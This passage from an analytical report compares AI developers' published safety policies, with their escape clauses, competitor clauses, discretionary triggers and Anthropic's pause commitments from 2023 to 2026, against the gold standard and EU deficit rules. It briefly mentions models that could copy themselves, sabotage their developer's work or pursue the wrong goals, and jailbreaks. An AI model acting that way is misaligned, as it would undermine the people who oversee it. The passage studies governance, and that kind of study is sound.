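| 1894–1902 | Off gold | About 2 points at first |
| After 1902 | Still off gold | About 0.5 points |

In the last row, Italy was still off gold, but it kept money growth low and often ran a budget surplus, and investors became more confident. They cared about the government's conduct as well as its formal promise, so the extra interest in earlier years was probably due to the deficits as much as the suspension.

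One can also object that historians find it easy to call an exit part of the rule once they know the government returned to it. Bordo and Kydland accept that it is hard to tell a temporary suspension from the end of the rule, and they look for evidence in contemporary debates and investors' expectations. The greenback bonds are useful because investors priced them before anyone knew whether payments would resume.

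Wars made good exceptions because everybody could see them. Bordo and Schwartz (1994), in *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*, think governments could also suspend payments in a financial crisis that they had not caused. But outsiders would find it harder to tell who had caused a crisis than whether there was a war, so they were more likely to suspect the government of escaping a promise it disliked. Bordo and Schwartz therefore consider it crucial that such a rule be simple and have few exceptions.

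Governments also had a selfish reason to return. A country that had repaid its wartime lenders in full could borrow more cheaply in the next war, and Bordo and Kydland suggest that England's return in 1821 helped it finance the First World War. The exit cost was therefore low if a suspension ended when people expected it to, and high if it didn't. An AI developer would have a similar incentive only if it expected to need people's trust again after the exit.

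### The European Union's deficit rules

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact limits government deficits to 3 percent of a country's yearly output and public debt to 60 percent. It also has rules on spending and on how fast countries must correct a breach. Governments are tempted to overspend before an election, and when a euro-area country does so, its neighbours bear some of the consequences. The rules have always allowed exceptions, but those exceptions and the bodies that enforce the rules have changed over time.

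France and Germany exceeded the 3 percent limit in 2002 and 2003. The European Commission recommended moving both to the last stage before sanctions. In November 2003, the member states' finance ministers declined and put the proceedings on hold. Each country could vote on the other's case, though not on its own. The European Court of Justice annulled the decision to put the proceedings on hold the following July, but by then the ministers had shown that they would not punish large members. In 2005, governments rewrote the Pact and gave themselves more room for exceptions.

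France and Germany broke the deficit rule in 2003 without using an escape clause, and the people who were supposed to enforce the rule let them. Both promised to bring their deficits below 3 percent by 2005, but neither had to show that an exception applied.

*Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules* (Larch and Santacroce, 2020) checked four of the Pact's rules against budget figures from 1998 to 2019 and found that countries complied in just over half of cases, with large and persistent differences between them. Governments did not necessarily break the law in the other cases, because the study counted only whether the figures met the limits and ignored the exceptions that the law allows. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*, which continues the work, also ignores them. Even so, a reader who relied on the headline limits to predict what governments would do would have been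 wrong nearly half the time.

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the EU activated a general escape clause for the first time. It covered all member states and stayed in force until the end of 2023. The pandemic was as easy to verify as a war. But the Commission justified the final year by citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices, so the exception outlasted its original reason, as England's suspension did after 1815.

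A separate national escape clause allows a single country to exceed its spending limits in exceptional circumstances. The country must apply, the Commission checks that the extra spending will not endanger the country's finances in the medium term, and the Council, which represents the national governments, decides. The Council must also set a time limit (Council of the EU, 2026, recommendation for Spain). On paper, this is better than how France and Germany escaped the rules in 2003, because the country has to show that the exception applies.

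The exception now covers most of the Union's 27 members. Finance ministers approved it for 15 member states in July 2025 to let them spend more on defence (Euronews, 2025). Spain became the eighteenth in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Spain authorised to activate Stability and Growth Pact flexibility*. Italy applied in September as the nineteenth, and Bonini (2026), in *Difesa ed energia, anche il Consiglio approva la flessibilità di spesa*, reported the Council's approval on 9 November.

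The clause has also grown to cover more kinds of spending. Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026) explains that it originally allowed extra defence spending of up to 1.5 percent of output a year from 2025 to 2028. In 2026 the EU extended it to measures that reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels, worth up to 0.3 percent a year and 0.6 percent in total, but kept the overall ceiling at 1.5 percent.

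A country that uses the clause has to apply publicly and pass a check, but it loses no money and little reputation when most of its neighbours have done the same. In March 2025 the Commission invited every member state to use the clause, so it was both promoting the exception and assessing each application. The exception may still have been justified, since European governments had strong reasons to rearm after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the case shows that a competent verifier can have its own reasons to approve.

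It is too early to know whether countries will return to the normal limits, but the national fiscal councils that monitor government budgets have doubts. In a survey by their association, the Network of EU IFIs, just over a quarter thought their country was likely to meet its 2026 spending target in full. Ninety percent considered defence spending an important risk to public finances, particularly as the escape clauses expire. A government that has hired soldiers and signed contracts for tanks will find it hard to cut that spending when its time limit arrives.

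### Competitor clauses in AI policies

AI developers usually want an exception in case competitors press ahead, whereas governments wanted theirs for wars and economic slumps. Both kinds of exception raise the same questions, including who verifies that the exception applies, what the party using it gives up, and how that party returns to its original promise.

METR's 2023 model clause lets a developer continue if less careful rivals press ahead, but the developer has to say openly that scaling up is no longer safe. A company would be reluctant to publish that statement, because customers, employees and lawmakers would read it, and a lawyer could quote it in court if the model later did damage. The statement also helps bring the developer back under the rule, because the company would at some point have to explain why scaling had become safe again or keep working under its own public warning.

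OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Its earlier framework contained a flat rule, which Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment quotes, that it could deploy only models whose remaining risk, after safeguards, it scored as "medium" or lower. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

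- It will first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It will publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It will assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It will keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

The event that triggers this clause is fairly easy to verify, because a company cannot release a model in secret. The clause doesn't apply if OpenAI merely suspects that a rival is training something dangerous. This makes it narrower than the argument against pausing unilaterally, which covers rivals that might overtake the developer in future. It is harder to establish whether the released system is high-risk and lacks comparable safeguards, and the announcement names no outsider who would do so. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership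 makes the final decision.

OpenAI would have to admit less than it would under METR's clause. It could satisfy the second condition by announcing that it had "adjusted its requirements in response to changes in the industry". Readers would learn that the rule had changed, but not that OpenAI considered its own model dangerous. In the running example's terms, OpenAI's exit cost is above zero, but probably well below that of declaring that scaling is no longer safe.

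The third condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. Once one company has released a dangerous model that anybody can use, a second such model adds little to the total danger, so OpenAI could truthfully say that its adjustment made no meaningful difference. The next company could say the same. If every developer measures only the danger it adds, each adjustment can meet the condition even if together they remove most of the industry's safeguards.

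The fourth condition limits this slide but doesn't prevent it. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, and OpenAI lowers its own safeguards to slightly above that level. Another company with an identical clause could then point to OpenAI's weaker safeguards and lower its own to slightly above OpenAI's. Both companies would still be more careful than the first developer, but they would have moved most of the way toward its level. The condition would protect more if it set a fixed minimum that did not depend on what the other developer had done.

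OpenAI's announcement sets no time limit on an adjustment and no condition for ending it. OpenAI promises to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, which could lead to a return to the original rule, but nobody could say that the return was late. By contrast, lenders to England in 1815 had at least a rough idea of when they were due gold, and the Council has to give Spain a date.

Other developers have written exceptions with even fewer obligations and even less to verify. In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. The company can rely on this sentence without waiting for a particular event or making an announcement. Since some developer will always have weaker protocols, the exception is available at almost any time. With such an exception, the promise would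 not bind the hypothetical developer in any of the three cases.

Meta's framework of the same month placed the exception inside the trigger. Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the company could not reduce the risk enough. On a natural reading, a model no longer meets this condition once a rival has released one that can do the same. The duty to stop then never applies, so Meta does not have to invoke an exception or acknowledge one. The idea behind this wording is sensible, because withholding a model prevents less harm if an equivalent is freely available. But the wording gives outsiders no occasion to check whether an equivalent is available.

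A rival's release also differs from a war in that the developer may have helped cause it. Bordo and Schwartz would excuse a government for suspending payments in a financial crisis only if the government had not brought the crisis on. A developer that raced ahead for two years may have frightened its rivals into releasing their models too early, and it would then be using an exception that it had helped to trigger. None of these clauses takes this into account. The developer could fairly reply that nobody can prove who provoked whom in a race among five or six companies, but that is also a reason to be suspicious of the exception.

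Written exceptions still have an advantage over quietly breaking a promise, and California's SB 53 has increased it by requiring developers to follow their published frameworks. A company can lawfully set aside a commitment if its framework contains an exception and it meets the stated conditions. Otherwise, it must pause, break the law or change the framework. OpenAI has promised an assessment to support any use of its clause, and a regulator could ask to see it.

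### Why nobody has used one

As of early December 2026, no developer is known to have invoked a competitor clause of this kind. OpenAI would have to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, and it has not announced one under the clause. Anthropic, which had put its version in a footnote, said in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Wording like Google DeepMind's or Meta's would let a developer continue without telling anybody, so the lack of an announcement from those companies is only weak evidence that they have not used the exception.

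The kindest explanation is that the conditions for using the exit haven't been met. Several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out dangerous capabilities, so a developer could often have kept its promise without being the only one to do so. Having to make a damaging admission might also have deterred a careful developer from using the exit, as it is supposed to.

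Another explanation is that developers could more easily revise their policies than invoke an exception. The Future of Life Institute judged that, by July 2026, four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, which they could do by publishing new versions of their policies. A revision doesn't require a company to show that a rival has released anything or to say that its own model is unsafe, and it leaves no original promise to return to.

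The hypothetical developer would make the same choice. If using an escape clause costs 15 but rewriting the policy costs only 5, the developer will rewrite the policy. Continuing then costs 8 + 5 = 13, so the developer pauses when its rival is far behind and a pause costs 10, but continues when a pause costs 20 or 35. The escape clause stays in the policy until the revision but never affects what the developer does.

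## Judgment calls: when the promiser decides whether its own condition is met

A developer that wants to avoid a pause may not have to rewrite its policy or use an escape clause. If the policy lets the company judge whether its model has reached the trigger, it can conclude that the model hasn't and carry on without announcing anything. It can also keep saying that its work is safe, whereas METR's model escape clause requires a developer that carries on to say that its work no longer is.

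### Four kinds of judgment wording

A policy can leave room for judgment in its trigger, its response, the standard the response must meet, and the choice of who decides. All four appear in policies that developers have published since 2025.

Anthropic's policy from May 2025 to February 2026 let a model keep its existing safeguards if "we determine that the model is sufficiently below the relevant Capability Thresholds". The company made this determination and also decided what "sufficiently" meant. It promised to treat a model as having passed a threshold by default if it could not show otherwise, but it also judged whether it had shown enough. A developer with the same wording and a worrying test result could call the result inconclusive, run more tests and choose the interpretation that avoided a pause, and it would not need an exception because the commitment would never take effect.

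Even an undisputed finding changes little if the response is optional. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They graded all twelve published policies and found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". A company cannot break such a promise, because it only permits the company to do something it could do anyway. Anthropic (2026) added a similar statement to its policy in April, explaining that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

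Other wording requires a response but lets the developer decide when it has done enough. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, its 2025 policy committed it to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The company could keep using temporary measures if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Developers rarely give outsiders a figure to check. According to Stelling and colleagues, none has set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit of 1 percent on successful jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules).

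The fourth kind of wording lets a named executive make the final decision. In its framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) explains that "Leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and that this person appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse a decision but does not have to approve it beforehand. So if a model reached the trigger and the group recommended a delay, the chief executive could still release the model without breaking the policy.

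A single policy can contain all four kinds of wording, in which case the developer pauses only if every judgment goes the strict way. Outsiders are most likely to notice a lenient judgment when an executive overrules a written recommendation and someone publishes it. They are least likely to notice one when the company concludes that its model never reached the trigger, because the release then looks like any other.

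### A penalty that outsiders seldom apply

Making the trigger a matter of judgment weakens a promise even if the penalty for breaking it stays the same. Outsiders can see that a developer has released a model, but they may be unable to tell whether the model had reached the trigger, and therefore whether there was a breach to punish.

Suppose the hypothetical developer faces a penalty of 20 for breaking its promise. If outsiders recognise every breach, continuing costs it 8 + 20 = 28. If vague wording means they recognise only three breaches in ten, the expected penalty falls to 0.3 × 20 = 6, and continuing costs 8 + 6 = 14. The developer then keeps its promise only if pausing costs 14 or less, instead of 28 or less. These figures are again illustrative.

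| Position of the nearest rival | Cost of pausing | Outsiders recognise every breach | Outsiders recognise three breaches in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 10 | Pauses | Pauses |
| Close | 20 | Pauses | Continues |
| Level | 35 | Continues | Continues |

The vague wording makes no difference when the rival is far behind, because the developer has little to gain by continuing, or when the rival is level, because a penalty of 20 was already too small. It matters when the rival is close, where the promise was worth 20 to the developer. If outsiders understand the wording, they no longer expect a pause, so the developer loses the gain of 30 and has an even chance of losing 14. Its expected result is −7, worse than the −4 from promising nothing.

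In this case, the promise would hold again if the penalty were raised to 40, since 0.3 × 40 = 12, or if the wording were clear enough for outsiders to recognise six breaches in ten. Clearer wording is probably easier to achieve, because a customer or a court that isn't sure whether a company broke its word or made an honest mistake will hesitate to impose even the original penalty, let alone double it.

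Vague wording leaves a developer worse off only if people read the policy carefully. If they take a vague promise at face value, the developer receives the 30 and then continues at the trigger, for an expected result of 30 − ½ × 14 = 23, compared with 20 for a strict promise that it kept. An unscrupulous developer therefore does best with a policy that sounds strict but leaves the important decisions to its own judgment.

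### When private knowledge justifies discretion

Honest developers have a better reason to want discretion. They know things outsiders can't check. Economists have studied this problem in central banks since the 1980s.

In the inflation model described earlier, the public knew everything the government knew. Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, gave the central bank a forecast that nobody else could see. If the bank expects people to want to hold more money, it should supply more, which need not cause inflation. But a bank that wants to surprise the public can pretend to have such a forecast. If inflation then rises, the public can't tell whether the bank cheated or made an honest mistake. The public can discourage cheating by treating any inflation above a certain level as a breach and expecting high inflation for some time afterward, but this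 will sometimes punish an honest bank for a bad forecast. Similarly, punishing an AI developer whenever a model proved dangerous after release would also punish developers whose tests had failed to reveal the danger.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, asked how much freedom society should give a central bank that has private knowledge of the economy. In their model, everyone agrees on what the bank should aim for, and the best arrangement is a simple legal cap on inflation that leaves the bank free below it. The cap should be lower when time inconsistency is more severe relative to the importance of the bank's private knowledge. If time inconsistency is severe enough, the bank should have no discretion.

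A small change to the earlier inflation model shows why. Suppose the right inflation rate for current conditions, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6 percent, and only the bank knows it. The loss is now

(π − θ)²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

where b is again the benefit of surprising the public. A bank with full discretion sets inflation at θ + b, so it responds to conditions but always overshoots by b. A fixed rate of 3 percent prevents the overshooting and ignores conditions. A cap lets the bank respond to conditions when θ is low and stops it from overshooting when θ is high. The best cap is the average of the right rates in all the cases where the cap restrains the bank, which works out at 6 − b for any b up to 3.

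| Benefit of surprise (b) | Loss with full discretion | Loss with a fixed rate of 3 percent | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 percent | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 percent | 1.11 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 percent | 1.5 |

When the temptation is weak, full discretion is much better than a fixed rate, and a cap is slightly better still. When b is 3, the bank would always like to exceed the cap, so the cap works as a fixed rate.

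Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reached a similar result for a saver. She will learn later how much she needs to spend, so she values flexibility, but she also expects to be tempted to overspend. The best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. Under conditions the paper specifies, the plan needs no other rule, and she can save as much more as she likes. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the paper's results. They showed that the best plan sometimes makes her destroy some money if she chooses certain options, even when her need for cash is greatest, which works much like an exit cost. Halac and Yared applied the same approach to governments prone to overspending, whose constitutions cannot prescribe a response to every shock.

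The cap and the minimum both restrict the promiser only in the direction it is tempted to go. A central bank is tempted to create too much inflation, so it needs a cap. An AI developer is tempted to take too few precautions, so by this reasoning its policy should set a minimum response and leave the developer free to do more.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a rule of this kind, which required the company to run a full set of tests if a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, could also order the tests at any time. The officer could require more testing but not less, whereas OpenAI gives its chief executive discretion in both directions.

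The theory also suggests that a developer should have less discretion as its rivals catch up. The hypothetical developer's temptation to continue at the trigger grows from 2 to 27 as its rival draws level. But competitor clauses in real policies tend to give developers more freedom when a rival threatens to overtake them. Defenders of these clauses could reply that a developer's private knowledge, for instance about what rivals are doing, matters more in a close race. If so, the right amount of discretion depends on whether the value of that knowledge grows faster than the temptation to misuse it.

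Private knowledge is a reason for discretion only if the promiser can't share it. In the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*, Kehoe explains that if a central bank knew nothing special, society could simply tell it what to do. He thinks the Federal Reserve should announce numerical targets and explain itself to Congress in detail whenever it misses one by more than a set amount. An AI developer has special knowledge of its models, but it can share a lot of it by showing outside evaluators its test results or letting them run their own tests. Its researchers' hunches about what the next training run will produce would be harder to share.

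In these models, the bank or the saver knows the true state of affairs and is only tempted to misreport it, but a developer often doesn't know how dangerous its AI model is. A minimum response based on a poor test could apply to a harmless model and miss a dangerous one, and neither the theory nor stricter wording can fix that.

### How people use ambiguity

A judgment can also go wrong when no one intends to cheat. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. When people could see the payoffs, about three quarters chose the even split.

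In another version, people could see only their own payoffs. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and people could find out which, for free, by clicking a button. Just under half did not click. When the $6 option left the stranger with $1, around 60 percent took it, compared with about a quarter when the payoffs were visible. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on the paper, confirmed the effect in a double-blind experiment that controlled for other explanations.

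Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes an experiment in which two people chose at the same time, and a third person lost out only if both chose selfishly. Each was much more likely to choose selfishly than someone choosing alone, since neither could be blamed alone. Something similar could happen in a company where an advisory group recommends, an executive decides and a board committee oversees the decision, because each can reasonably expect the others to catch a mistake. The company's staff may also share a rosy view of its models, and *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* notes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers hold it too.

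When a developer skips a test or runs it half-heartedly, it is doing something similar to the people who didn't click the button. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Disclosing this was the opposite of wilful ignorance, but the episode shows that whether a model is found to have reached a trigger can depend on how thoroughly its developer tests it.

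The experiments involved small groups and a few dollars, so they can't show how often executives deceive themselves when billions are at stake. Participants behaved much better when the consequences were plain, so clear wording might improve a company's conduct even if nobody enforces it.

### How much judgment the published policies allow

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 and Cohere in last place at 8, with a median of 18. A company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most developers could raise their scores a great deal by adopting what their competitors already do.

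The developers' policies often specify who will meet to decide whether to go ahead with a model and which reports they will read, but not which test result would make the developer stop. Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50 percent for these decision procedures. None scored more than 50 percent for a commitment to stop if safeguards fell short, and eight scored 25 percent or less.

Two companies moved further toward judgment wording while Stelling and colleagues were at work. xAI's February 2025 draft used "would" for its commitments, but by August the company had changed this to "may" throughout. For example, a promise to immediately notify law enforcement became "may notify". Google DeepMind had written that it "will" update its safety arguments after release, and changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also removed a figure from one of its triggers, which had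 described AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example by a factor of two, compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. The new version refers only to "historical rates".

The scores are weaker evidence against discretionary wording than they look, because the graders gave "we may consider" fewer points than "we will" on principle. They also assessed only what companies had written, so a careful developer with a vague policy would have scored badly. The report discloses that SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Any such grading also requires judgment. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, had proposed seven criteria with grades from A to F, and warned that many of them were hard to measure objectively.

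Stelling and colleagues also suggest that discretion may be appropriate if a policy is mainly a tool for a company's own learning. This is a fair defence of an unpublished policy, but developers publish their policies partly to win the trust of employees, customers and lawmakers, who can rely only on what the text requires.

Coggins and colleagues used affordance analysis, a method from the study of how people use objects and technology, to sort the provisions of OpenAI's framework by how strongly they steer those who apply them. A provision might allow, encourage, request or demand an action. In the researchers' view, the framework requests tests for parts of only three of 24 risk categories and demands none. They used "refuse", their strongest label for a prohibition, only once, for the provision that stops the Safety Advisory Group from blocking a decision by the company's leadership.

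Their conclusion that the framework guarantees nothing goes too far in one respect, because it rests partly on the document being "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no published policy could require anything, however strict its wording. They also discount oversight by the board's safety committee because the chief executive co-leads it, but their source is the May 2024 announcement of its founding, and he left the committee that September. Their analysis of the chief executive's powers under the framework is sound. It also shows a limit of California's SB 53, because OpenAI would still be following its published framework if the chief executive overruled the safety group.

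### Whether strict responses distort the finding

Strict responses are usually easier to write than precise triggers, but Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that combining a mandatory pause with a vague trigger backfires. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, if the company found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone. He thought this would do the company great damage and the public little good. As a result, he writes, there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he disliked working under that pressure.

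If he is right, a stricter response only moves a policy's discretion into the trigger, where outsiders are less likely to see it.

In the running example, a full pause would cost the developer 35 if it were level with its rival. Finding that its model has not reached the trigger would save it 27. If the policy instead required a lighter response that cost 10 in all, perhaps a short delay and an outside test, the same finding would save it only 2. With a penalty of 20 and outsiders who recognise three breaches in ten, the developer carries out any response that costs up to 14. It would therefore carry out the lighter response but avoid the full pause by finding that the trigger had not been reached, so in this case the more modest promise protects the public better.

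One of Anthropic's last decisions under its old policy illustrates how subjective a trigger can become. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model reaches once it can fully do the job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. But Anthropic added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's own default was to treat the threshold as crossed unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it, but outsiders could not tell how close the decision had been.

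This supports Karnofsky's claim that the finding had become a matter of judgment, but it doesn't show that a strict response was the cause. Crossing AI R&D-4 would not have required a pause if the safeguards were ready. Anthropic would have needed a security standard it had already adopted and a written case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue the wrong goals. The assessment became subjective even though the consequence was fairly light, so the main reason was probably that the ability is hard to measure. A heavier consequence would have given Anthropic a stronger incentive to exploit the same uncertainty.

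Anthropic's handling of the doubt also shows the advantage of promising an undemanding response. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by every later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 without having to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. A company can easily accept a duty to write a report in a doubtful case, but it would fight hard over a duty to stop work for a year.

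Karnofsky's solution was to drop the strict consequence. He expects honest risk reports to be easier to write when a particular conclusion no longer forces the company to pause. This is plausible, but a company that described its own model as very dangerous would still face pressure from its customers, its investors and the government. The honest report would also have less effect, since the company could publish it and carry on as before.

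The pressure he describes is evidence that the old policy had some force. If everyone at Anthropic had regarded the promise to pause as empty, nobody would have worried about a finding that triggered it. Staff might have feared the embarrassment of breaking the promise more than the pause itself, but that kind of penalty makes a promise work.

His objection applies when a strict response depends on a finding the company makes about itself. A company that stood to lose 35 would also put pressure on an outside evaluator, but the evaluator would not bear that loss. Karnofsky doubts that suitable evaluators are easy to find. They would need access to highly sensitive information, and Anthropic would have little recourse if they misjudged it in public. They would also need to be independent, but many Anthropic employees have friends in the community the evaluators would come from, and might donate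 to the nonprofits those evaluators work for. These are real obstacles, though he also reports that Anthropic had already begun an outside review of its latest risk report.

A developer in this position can therefore drop the strict response or let someone else decide whether the condition has been met. Anthropic dropped the strict response two weeks after its decision on Claude Opus 4.6.

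## How Anthropic's pause commitment changed, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic keeps its old policies online, so anyone can trace the pause commitment from its first wording in 2023 to its removal in 2026. The table compares the trigger, the required response and the exit in five of the policy's nine versions.

| Version | Trigger | Response if safeguards are not ready | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model sets off a warning test | Pause training or delay release | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
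| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic cannot show that a model is well below a threshold | Equivalent interim measures or, failing that, withdrawal of the model, deletion of its weights and a pause in training | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0, with a narrower security standard | As in 2.0 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could double the pace of AI progress, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all such rivals are well protected | Delay | The duty lapses when neither condition about rivals holds |
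| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, with a revised definition of the model | Delay; in other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | As in 3.0 |

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic based its first policy on a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models then needed only the second level of safeguards, ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to protect them.

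Anthropic would test for these abilities every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) had grown fourfold. If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write better tests and add them to the policy before resuming. Otherwise, it would not resume until it had defined the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

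The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state's recklessness would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote, Anthropic refused to treat a dangerous model as acceptable just because other companies' models were dangerous too, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

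### A wider exit and a stricter burden of proof

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it had found some of the rules hard to follow. It disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. In one area, its tests had not been designed to show that a model was still a safe margin below the danger level, and it had no technique for measuring that margin with confidence. Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

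The new version let Anthropic choose its evidence instead of tying the company to particular tests. But Anthropic had to make a case that a model was well below each threshold, and if it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. This default led Anthropic to activate ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, while the evidence of danger was still unclear.

The required response became softer. If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if these measures failed, and it expected this to be rare. It still promised that, until ASL-3 security was in place, it would pause training any model at least as capable as the one that needed the safeguards.

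Anthropic then made the exception much broader. In a new footnote, it wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to act. It reasoned that its own models would add little to the danger, which is close to the excuse it had refused a year earlier. It kept part of its earlier position by still measuring a model's danger against the online resources of 2023, so a rival's model could not make its own look harmless.

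Anthropic attached this footnote to a sentence about how it would change the policy, and in 2023 it had put the emergency exception under the same heading. Both exceptions therefore amounted to advance notice of how Anthropic might use its power to amend the policy. The board had to approve any change after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, but neither could be expected to oppose other changes just because there was no emergency.

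### A narrower standard, days before it applied

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which specifies the kinds of thieves a model's weights must be protected from. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model.

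All of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2 when version 2.2 took effect. Anthropic says in its announcement of version 3.0 that it first used ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so the company narrowed the standard at most 17 days before first having to meet it.

Anthropic explained that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than a theft. Few employees could steal a model, so excluding them from the standard hardly changed the risk. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on anything discovered in the spring of 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had.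 He thinks the company probably met the lower standard even without some of the controls it had worked hardest on.

Without the change, Anthropic might have had to delay its next model, find an interim measure effective against its own engineers, or argue that the old wording had never meant what some of its staff thought. Outsiders can't tell which of these it would have had to do. But the timing fits a revision prompted by the approaching deadline rather than by new evidence.

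### The end of the general promise

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic split its old duties into plans it would carry out whatever its rivals did and recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not follow alone. It promised to keep its ASL-3 protections but moved stronger security, the kind needed to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, to the recommendations. It kept the duty to delay only in the two cases described earlier, when it has a significant lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong protections.

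*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a change in Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Both policies would lead to the same safeguards if everyone knew what competitors were doing. When nobody knows, the old default favoured caution, while the new one favours continuing development.

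Anthropic also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which it had found very hard to rule out two weeks earlier, and the duty to write a safety case when a model crossed it. It partly replaced the threshold with a new category for models in a position to sabotage the company's work. Anthropic promised to describe the risk from these models in regular Risk Reports. It said it expected to be able to make a strong argument for their safety, but did not guarantee this.

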